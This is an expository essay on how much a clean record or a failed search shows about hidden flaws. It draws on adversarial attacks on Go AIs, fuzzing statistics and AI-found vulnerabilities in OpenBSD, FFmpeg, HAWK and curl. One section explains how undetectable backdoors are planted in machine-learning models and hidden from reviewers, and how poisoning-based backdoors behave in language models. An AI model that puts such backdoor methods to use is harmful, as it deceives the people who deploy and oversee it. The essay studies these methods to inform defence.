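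Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had had over twice as much training against the ring attack. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to beat the attacker. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. All three lost to newly trained attackers:

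| Repaired program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
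| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the stone gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The new ring attacks differ from the old one in the shape of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, but the repaired programs didn't generalise from one version to the next.

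The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when the December 2023 version of KataGo examined 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually close the gap. But finding those attacks takes a lot of computing, and the nine rounds used 18 times as much on the attackers as on the defence.

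If a developer fixes a trigger and the old attack then fails thousands of times, the new clean record covers only the old attacker's Q. Playing better in ordinary games isn't evidence of a fix either. According to KataGo's own updates, the volunteers who train it got a new and very strong network in April 2026. To find out whether the ring attack still works on that network, somebody would have to train a new attacker against it.

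Results from other games are mostly similar. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, though this result rests on one training run per agent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that removes some of a player's available moves. In a family of small poker games, choosing which moves to remove did more damage than removing them at random, and the advantage grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 times as much damage with 50 states to 4.8 times as much with 5,531.

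Ordinary training sometimes makes a system harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for the bidding game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained specifically against it won about 1.0 units per round early in its training but only about 0.25 later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against other players were generally harder to exploit than agents trained alone, but a trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every agent.

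### Triggers that give no hint

Both searches depended on a partial signal. When the finished system gave too little of it, the researchers got the signal from weaker versions of the system. Cryptography can be used to build triggers that give no such signal.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved, so it plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its secret control the model's output. It can then sell applicants a small change to their details that gets them approved, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

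Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered details serve as a signature on the rest of the application, and the model changes its decision only when the signature is valid. An almost correct signature works no better than a random one, so a searcher can't improve a guess step by step. If each guess had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, a searcher making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years.

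Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if they can query both models as often as they like. Seeing altered applications that trigger the backdoor doesn't help someone without the key make a new one.

In this case D(F) is practically zero, and Q(F) is 1 for the company and practically zero for everyone else. A clean record and a failed search are therefore both almost certain whether or not the backdoor exists. A reviewer who initially put the chance of such a backdoor at 5% should still put it at 5% after a billion clean decisions and a year of fruitless testing.

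How much we learn from a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose the reviewer gives the same 5% chance that a twelve-condition trigger exists, and the search would find such a trigger 99% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about one in 1,900. If the search would find the trigger only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 2.6%. Testers can measure how well a search works by planting triggers, as they can test a monitor by planting failures, but the result covers only the kinds of trigger they thought to plant.

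Someone who can inspect the model might notice a signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor from a reviewer who has the training data and every number in the finished model. They do this for two learning methods, random Fourier features and a neural network with one hidden layer, both far simpler than a modern language model. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Finding the backdoor would then require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

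Somebody has to plant these backdoors on purpose, and the proofs don't show that ordinary training ever creates such a trigger by accident. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is also more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, so training has to learn the rule from them. A defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and recover the rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and recovery both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

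Kaneko proves that a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's trigger rule once enough examples of the trigger are available. This doesn't help much with a clean record, which contains no such examples, and Kaneko explicitly leaves aside how to detect a backdoor or find a first trigger. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the model's weights or controls the random numbers used in training.

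A customer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to every input before the model sees it, which can destroy the hidden signal. But the customer has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design around it. They also show that signature-based backdoors can survive brief retraining, so that isn't a reliable defence. The customer could instead supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This works best when the company provides only computing power, and is much harder when the customer also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

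## How to read the results of a fuzzing campaign

*Fuzzing* means testing a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. A fuzzing campaign is a single run of such tests, and its *yield curve* plots the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent looking. Researchers have measured yield curves better for fuzzing than for any other kind of search, because fuzzers log the time of every discovery and anyone can repeat a campaign. When the curve goes flat, the campaign has stopped finding new failures and begun a small clean record, which differs from an incident-free deployment record in that it comes from a deliberate search.

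### How a fuzzer works

In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software research, Marcel Böhme used a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one.

A *blackbox* fuzzer generates inputs without looking at the program. Each character has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that picks all four at random needs about 4 billion inputs on average to cause the crash.

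A *coverage-guided* fuzzer, also called a greybox fuzzer, watches which parts of the code each input reaches:

1. It starts with one or more inputs, called seeds.
2. It picks a seed and changes it at random.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which code ran.
4. If the program crashes, it reports a bug. If the input reached new code, it keeps the input as another seed. Then it returns to step 2.

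Suppose the fuzzer changes one character at a time, starting from a random seed. It has a one in four chance of picking the first character and a one in 256 chance of changing it to "b", so getting the "b" takes 1,024 tries on average. The new input gets past the first check, so the fuzzer keeps it as a second seed. Half the tries now go to the original seed, which no longer helps, so reaching "ba" takes another 2,048. The last two characters take 3,072 and 4,096. The total is about 10,000 tries instead of 4 billion, because the fuzzer gets feedback on partial progress, as the searcher did in the twelve-condition example.

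A *whitebox* fuzzer analyses the program's checks and works out an input for each path through the code. The toy program has five paths, so the fuzzer needs about three inputs to find the bug. But the analysis can be slow, and Böhme's computer could run all 4 billion random inputs in 6.3 seconds, so random fuzzing is sometimes faster.

### What one more bug costs

Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the yield grows with effort in *Fuzzing*. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. LibFuzzer ran for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing platform for open-source software, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. AFL ran for four days on each of five other programs and for 90 days on the XML library libxml2. The researchers repeated every campaign four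 to 20 times.

They then estimated what more machines would have achieved, without running them, by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines. Six hours on one machine, for example, counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

Böhme and Falk state two main laws:

- Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines.
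- Finding each further bug in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

If each further bug requires a doubling, for example, then ten more bugs require 1,024 times as many machines.

Discoveries rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, which is the evidence that a steady increase in discoveries requires exponentially more machines. A perfect line would have an R² of 100%. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, R² was 98.8% for the number of campaigns that found a crash and at least 99.6% for two measures of code reached. For the known vulnerabilities, it was 97.3% or 98.6%, depending on the length of the campaign. The fits are very good, but they cover a short range, only one to eight machines for OSS-Fuzz, and a total that can never fall is fairly easy to fit.

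The law fit AFL's results less closely, mostly because progress was even slower than it predicts. R² for the share of its coverage map that AFL filled ranged from 73% to 98% across the six programs. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk therefore word the law as "linearly more" discoveries "or less".

The law that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time has less independent support than it seems to. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the times by the number of machines, so their method guaranteed this result. In a small experiment with real parallel fuzzers, 32 fuzzers did little better than blackbox fuzzers unless they shared their seeds.

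Böhme and Falk illustrate the laws with Google, which has fuzzed software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose these machines find nothing new in a month, and Google then uses 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, for another month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. According to Böhme and Falk, an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month, and an attacker with 250 million would find at most five.

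The 15% seems too low. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so finding five bugs works out to about 0.75 per doubling. If bugs turn up independently at that rate, the attacker with 5 million machines has about a 53% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be near 15% if the hundredfold increase had revealed only one bug. The example still shows that each new bug takes more and more machines to find, but a defender who has just found five bugs shouldn't expect to be safe from a rival with twice the machines.

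### Why the cost rises

Böhme and Falk explain the exponential cost by treating bugs like species in a forest, a few of them common and most of them very rare. Suppose a program has six bugs, each ten times rarer than the one before, and a blackbox fuzzer runs it on random inputs. The table gives the chance that the fuzzer has found each bug:

| One input in … triggers the bug | After 1 million inputs | After 10 million | After 100 million | After 1 billion |
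|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 million | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 million | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 million | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Average number of bugs found** | **1.7** | **2.7** | **3.7** | **4.7** |

Each tenfold increase in inputs adds one bug. At any moment the fuzzer has almost certainly found the more common bugs but not the rarer ones, so only one or two have a realistic chance of being found next. The faults in IBM's software varied in frequency in a similar way.

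The law depends on this spread. If each of the six bugs were triggered by one input in 10 million, the fuzzer would find an average of 0.6 of them in a million inputs, 3.8 in 10 million and practically all six in 100 million. The curve would then flatten because no bugs remained. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their law fails when all bugs are equally likely or only one exists. In their simulations with widely spread frequencies, the total for 1,000 species rose in a nearly straight line, though they offer this as an explanation, not a proof.

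### Estimating what is left

The *Good–Turing estimate* can be used when a campaign stops to estimate the chance that the next input would have revealed something new. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes. It is the number of things seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of observations, n. If a fuzzer caused 40 different kinds of crash in 10 million inputs, and 12 of them happened only once, the chance that the next input causes a new kind of crash is about 12 in 10 million.

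To see why this works, suppose one input triggers a bug with probability p. The probability that n inputs trigger it exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that all n miss it and the next one triggers it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare bug, the first probability is almost exactly n times the second. Summing over all bugs shows that the expected number triggered exactly once is about n times the probability that the next input triggers a new one.

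The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on a simulated codebook with 17,576 three-letter keys, some used much more often than others. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared before.

If a campaign has found no crashes at all, the formula gives zero, which nobody should believe. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gets round this by counting paths through the program as well as crashes. A first crash is also something new, so the chance of a new crash can't be higher than the chance of something new in general. He ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and it never crashed. The first day went like this:

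| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Taken alone, the time since the last discovery was misleading both times. It made the search look stuck at 12 hours, when new paths were still coming quickly, and productive at 24 hours, when they had become rare.

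A related formula estimates how many paths remain undiscovered. It squares the number of paths seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. At 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared once and 70 had appeared twice, which gives 447²/(2 × 70), or about 1,430 undiscovered paths. Adding the 4,944 already found gives an estimated total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably almost a fifth too high.

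For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a tighter bound. After 124.8 million independent inputs without a crash, the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 2.4×10⁻⁸ per input, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure for new paths. Good–Turing is more useful for judging whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour, which might include new kinds of failure. Both calculations assume that the fuzzer draws inputs from one fixed distribution, but AFL changes that distribution as it runs.

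### When the fuzzer learns

The coverage-guided fuzzer can't crash the toy program with a single change until it has found an input that starts with "bad", which takes about 6,000 tries on average. After that, each try has a one in 4,096 chance of causing the crash. A tester who calculated the risk from the first 6,000 tries would have no reason to expect this, because the fuzzer had not yet found that input.

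*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes a problem called *adaptive bias*. The chance of finding a given error rises during a greybox campaign, so estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically underestimate the remaining risk. If an engineer stops when such an estimate reaches an acceptable level, getting the actual risk down to that level may take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a record of search, because the best search methods learn during the search.

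The 2021 paper proposed new estimators that allow for adaptive bias. One, Reset, counts only what has appeared exactly once since the fuzzer last added a seed. Another, Mean Local, makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both on eight programs. On average, Reset underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600, and Mean Local overestimated it by a factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme's improved version of Mean Local still overestimated it by a factor of about 33.

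Their improvement fixes a different problem, which also affects blackbox fuzzing. When one input first enters a large unexplored part of a program, it may run a thousand pieces of code for the first time, and Good–Turing counts every one. In their example, the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21 after a single input, though no probability can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached anything seen only once, so each input adds at most one to the count. The example has three such inputs in 100, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

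The new estimator can save a lot of time. Suppose a tester of the database program SQLite plans to stop blackbox fuzzing when the chance of reaching new code falls to one in 1,000. The chance fell that far after about six minutes. The tester would have continued for almost six hours using Good–Turing, but for only seven minutes using the new estimator. But most new code contains no bug, so even the new estimator overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350 in four programs with bugs to find.

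None of these figures measures how bad the next failure could be. *Differential fuzzing* looks for similar inputs that make a program behave differently. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates the risk that a longer campaign would reveal a larger difference than any seen so far. It uses extreme value theory, which forecasters have also applied to language models' worst queries.

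### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop a fuzzing campaign when it reaches new code too slowly. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of a threshold of ten new branches every 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to manage a budget, but it provides little evidence of safety, because the next branch reached may contain a bug.

A more ambitious rule is to continue until the fuzzer has reached nearly everything it can reach, which requires estimating how much that is. Researchers have often treated the coverage at which a campaign levelled off as the true total. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, find this unsatisfactory because new behaviours become exponentially harder to find. They propose testing estimators on artificial programs whose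 reachable code is known in advance. For real programs, they suggest grouping the same campaign's results into 15-minute blocks and then into 60-minute blocks. A reliable estimator should give about the same total both times.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a newer criterion. It treats the estimate of total reachable code as reliable once the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice. In theory, the fuzzer gains little from feedback after that point. But the proof assumes that inputs reach every piece of code equally often, the case in which Böhme and Falk's law fails. Attanayake and colleagues also point out that, in an earlier study, coverage had clearly levelled off in almost none of the real programs after seven days of fuzzing.

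### What a flat curve means

A yield curve can look flat while the fuzzer is still finding bugs at the usual rate for its effort. In the six-bug program, each tenfold increase in inputs reveals one more bug on average. If a campaign runs a billion inputs, there is a 72% chance that the second half reveals nothing new. The chance is 27% for the last tenfold increase, from 100 million to a billion, and only 2% for the last hundredfold increase. The significance of a flat curve therefore depends on how many times the total effort has multiplied since the last discovery. Three months without a new bug mean little after three years of searching, but they mean a lot if the last discovery came on the first day of the campaign.

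A curve that stays flat through a large increase in effort is good evidence that a rival using the same method will find few new bugs. Suppose a defender runs 100 million inputs on the six-bug program and fixes every bug found. A rival who runs the same blackbox fuzzer on 100 million fresh inputs will find an average of only 0.33 remaining bugs. With ten times as many inputs as the defender, the rival will find about one on average, and with a hundred times as many, about two.

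Some of this protection holds for any single bug, however rare it is. If each side has a chance x of finding the bug, the chance that the defender misses it and the rival finds it is x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. The maximum rises to about 38% if the rival makes twice as many tries, and to about 72% with ten times as many. With many undiscovered bugs these chances add up, and the rival may need only one. This limit on each bug is still the strongest reassurance a record of search can give, and a record of ordinary use gives nothing comparable. It applies only if the defender has fixed the bugs already found, since a rival can easily find those again.

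However, the curve depends on the fuzzing method as well as the program. Böhme warns in a footnote that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate by applying its particular kinds of change to its seeds. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code outside its search space.

Even the same fuzzer may do better on another run. Schiller (2026) found that restarting a coverage-guided fuzzer from time to time helps it explore more code and find more bugs, because the seeds it has already collected can limit its exploration. A curve may also start rising again without a restart. In Böhme and Falk's 90-day test of libxml2, AFL's progress followed one straight line, then suddenly increased and settled onto another that could not have been predicted from the first.

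A different method can make a much larger difference. Suppose an image program checks a 32-bit checksum before it reads the rest of a file. Only about one randomly changed file in 4 billion will pass. Nothing in the program's behavior shows when a wrong checksum is close to the right one, so the fuzzer's curve soon goes flat with most of the code untested. Someone who reads the code can add a step that corrects the checksum after every change, and the fuzzer will then reach the rest of the program at once. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed and that better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude.

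The exponential law therefore describes what a rival gains by buying more machines, but doesn't limit the gain from a better search method. A billion random inputs would miss the toy program's crash 79% of the time, while a coverage-guided fuzzer finds it in about 10,000 tries and a whitebox fuzzer in about three. The same can happen with real software. In the video library FFmpeg, for example, a more capable searcher found a bug that fuzzers had missed.

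## What more capable searchers found in well-tested software and cryptography

A failed search is weak evidence about what a better searcher would find. Four cases from 2026 illustrate this. In each, an AI model searched a product that had already been through decades of use, years of fuzzing or repeated expert review. One model found weaknesses that everyone else had missed in the operating system OpenBSD, the video library FFmpeg and the signature scheme HAWK, though it at first found almost nothing in the file-transfer program curl.

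Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs in early 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a bug might be, and ran the program to check. The researchers started many copies, each on a different file, beginning with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs.

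### A number that no real connection produces

OpenBSD is known mainly for its security, and Anthropic notes that people use it to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The bug is in code from 1998 that reduces how much data a computer has to resend when some is lost. The sending computer numbers every byte. If bytes 11 to 14 get lost, the receiver can reply that it has the later bytes, so the sender needs to resend only the four missing ones. The sender keeps a list of these missing ranges and updates it with each reply.

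OpenBSD crashes if a single reply closes the only hole on the list and also adds a new one, because the code tries to attach the new hole to an entry it has just deleted. This looks impossible, because the reply would have to start at or before the hole but also after the highest byte the receiver has acknowledged, which lies beyond the hole.

However, the numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the hole is at 12 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 1. Half past six is six and a half hours after 12 but five and a half hours before it, so OpenBSD places it before 12. It is also five and a half hours after 1, so OpenBSD places it after 1. A reply that starts at half past six therefore meets both conditions and crashes the machine.

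Genuine replies never start there, because they concern recently sent data, whose numbers are close together. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start, so an attacker could start the range at any number. If the hole and the highest acknowledged byte are 4,000 bytes apart, about one starting number in a million works. A fuzzer can easily make a million tries, but someone would first have had to aim it at this code and set up a connection with exactly one hole.

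Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000. This was the most serious bug they found, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole campaign better indicates what an attacker would have had to spend. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding the bug, 37% of thousand-run campaigns would miss it by chance. Their operators could then truthfully report that one of the world's best models had searched OpenBSD a thousand times without finding it.

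### 65,536 slices in one frame

Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg. Security researchers have fuzzed it with millions of files and written papers on how to fuzz it. Its H.264 video decoder still contained a mistake from 2003, which became dangerous when developers reorganised the code in 2010.

H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to, and uses 65,535, the largest number a table entry can hold, to mean "no slice". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty place next to that slice as one of its blocks, and writes a few bytes outside its allocated memory.

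Real video has a handful of slices per frame. An ordinary 4K frame has only 32,400 blocks, so it couldn't have 65,536 slices even with one block in each, and normal playback would never have revealed the bug. Fuzzing was also unlikely to find it, although automated tools had already tested the faulty line. A frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with six, so a coverage-guided fuzzer gets almost no sign that it is closer to the bug. Someone who reads the code can notice the problem without any video, because the table holds 16-bit numbers and the counter is 32-bit, though human reviewers had missed this too.

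The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the slice bug as critical, because they think it would be hard to turn a few misplaced bytes into a working attack.

### Ten takeovers that weaker models missed

Carlini and colleagues also ran different models on the same programs, which directly measures how much a record depends on the searcher. They ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects from Google's fuzzing platform. They graded crashes from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

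Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes at grades 1 and 2, one at grade 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 at grades 1 and 2 and a handful at grades 3 and 4. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

By the rule of three, 7,000 runs of Opus 4.6 without a takeover give 95% confidence that it would succeed in fewer than one run in 2,300. Mythos Preview succeeded in about one run in 700. The bound is valid, but it covers only further runs by the same model.

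### Two years of expert review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers had entered it in a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, to choose new standards. Nobody had deployed it, so its record consisted entirely of attempts to find flaws, including two rounds of expert review over two years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, a small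 version that the designers published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the contest the day after Anthropic published it.

The experts had come very close to finding the attack on HAWK themselves. HAWK's security depends on hiding the structure of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry that broke one of the assumptions behind HAWK, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve the security bits, but they also presented their work as grounds for confidence in the amended assumption. The attack that Straznickas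 and Weis (2026) published for Anthropic finds such a symmetry using a technique by Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, and then recovers the key by van Gent and Pulles's method.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas recalls that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. A count of successful attacks would have shown none of this. NIST was more careful when it kept HAWK in the contest in May 2026. It called for a fuller understanding of the scheme's relatively new security assumptions, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*.

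Two years of review may also have involved less work than it sounds. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind this whole branch of cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

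For about the same money, Mythos Preview made much less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES became a standard in 2001, and cryptographers have searched it for weaknesses ever since. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That version uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The faster attack still needs far more data than anyone could collect, and it doesn't affect the full cipher.

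In its first runs on AES, the model also wrote that nobody could improve on the known attacks and that there was "nothing easy to find". It found the faster attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. With HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work. When a capable model finds nothing, it may therefore only have given up early. Anyone who relies on such a result should check how long the model searched and which ideas it dismissed without testing.

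### One flaw in curl, then fifty more

curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its developers have fuzzed it for years, and outside experts have audited it several times. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, the developers also scanned it with several AI tools, which led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

On 6 May curl's maintainers received the results of a first scan with Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. They accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, on daniel.haxx.se, that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was significantly better than the AI tools he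 had used before.

Stenberg granted that those tools had come first and had easier bugs to find. A short list of findings can mean that the search was weak or that the program has few bugs left, and only further searches can show which. In this case they found plenty, and the next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one of them dated from March 2001. The Mythos scan had reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes one that was in every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, the newest release at the time of the scan. It takes effect only if an application uses an extremely rare option.

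Stenberg's doubts about the scan were therefore justified. But the comparison with OpenBSD isn't quite fair to the model, because it had a thousand runs on OpenBSD and only a single initial scan of curl.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list. Within days, the security company Aisle sent him 29 reports, and the maintainers soon recognised six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for Aisle and had every reason to publicise the comparison, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were vulnerabilities.

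In September, Anthropic's new scanning service found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. A malicious server could interrupt an upload and make curl use memory it had already released, which in the worst case would let the server run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg thinks this would be extremely difficult in practice and expects most attempts would only cause a crash. His account doesn't date the flaw, so it may be newer than the May scan. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the same service sent 45 more reports in November. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low-severity.

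When the Mythos scan arrived in May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history. By mid-October, *curl 8.23.0*, on daniel.haxx.se, put the total of security fixes at 239. The 51 additions presumably include the one from the scan. Nearly all the later flaws were of low or medium severity, so the May result was a fairly good guide to how serious the remaining flaws were, though a poor one to how many there were.

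Whether a flaw's absence from ordinary use is reassuring depends on who controls the input. Stenberg complains that AI tools tend to report "problems that no user ever ran into", such as combinations of options that no real application would choose. In curl, such flaws usually matter less because the application's programmer chooses the options and an attacker can't change them. The OpenBSD flaw didn't appear in normal use either, but there the attacker supplied the number.

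### Use, search and repair

The faulty code in OpenBSD had handled 27 years of real traffic, and FFmpeg had played real video for 16 years after its bug became dangerous. Real inputs never contained the triggers for these bugs, so another century of the same use would have added no evidence. AES and curl had much better records, because people had spent years trying to break them in many different ways. Curl's developers also fixed what those people found.

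The variety of methods probably mattered as much as the amount of searching. FFmpeg had been fuzzed extensively, but fuzzing was poorly suited to finding a bug that needed 65,536 slices to trigger. Serious bugs remained even after the Mythos search. In August 2026, Aisle announced six high and critical vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, including one that had survived for 19 years.

These cases make it hard to argue that a flaw is safe because finding it would cost too much. The campaigns cost between about $10,000 and $100,000, which many criminal groups and every government can afford. The cases don't show how often old software hides serious flaws. Anthropic chose its examples from a large number of finds, and in April it could discuss fewer than 1% of them because the rest had no fix yet.

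Two searchers who use different methods can also help to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second searcher found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If the same flaws are easy for both searchers, the true number will be higher. Both must also search the same version before anyone repairs it. At curl, the maintainers kept fixing flaws between searches, which was good for users but removed most of the overlap this calculation requires.

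A record of failed searches becomes weaker evidence as searchers improve. According to Anthropic, language models took only a year to go from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A search that found nothing in 2025, even if it was thorough for its time, may be weak evidence of what a model could find at the end of 2026.

### Repairing a program and retraining a model

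Programmers could close the hole in OpenBSD by checking the start of an acknowledged range as well as its end. That one check would stop any reply with an impossible start from reaching the faulty code, whoever sends it. The rest of the system stays the same, so earlier evidence about it still counts. This is why repeatedly finding and fixing flaws can gradually make a program like curl safer.

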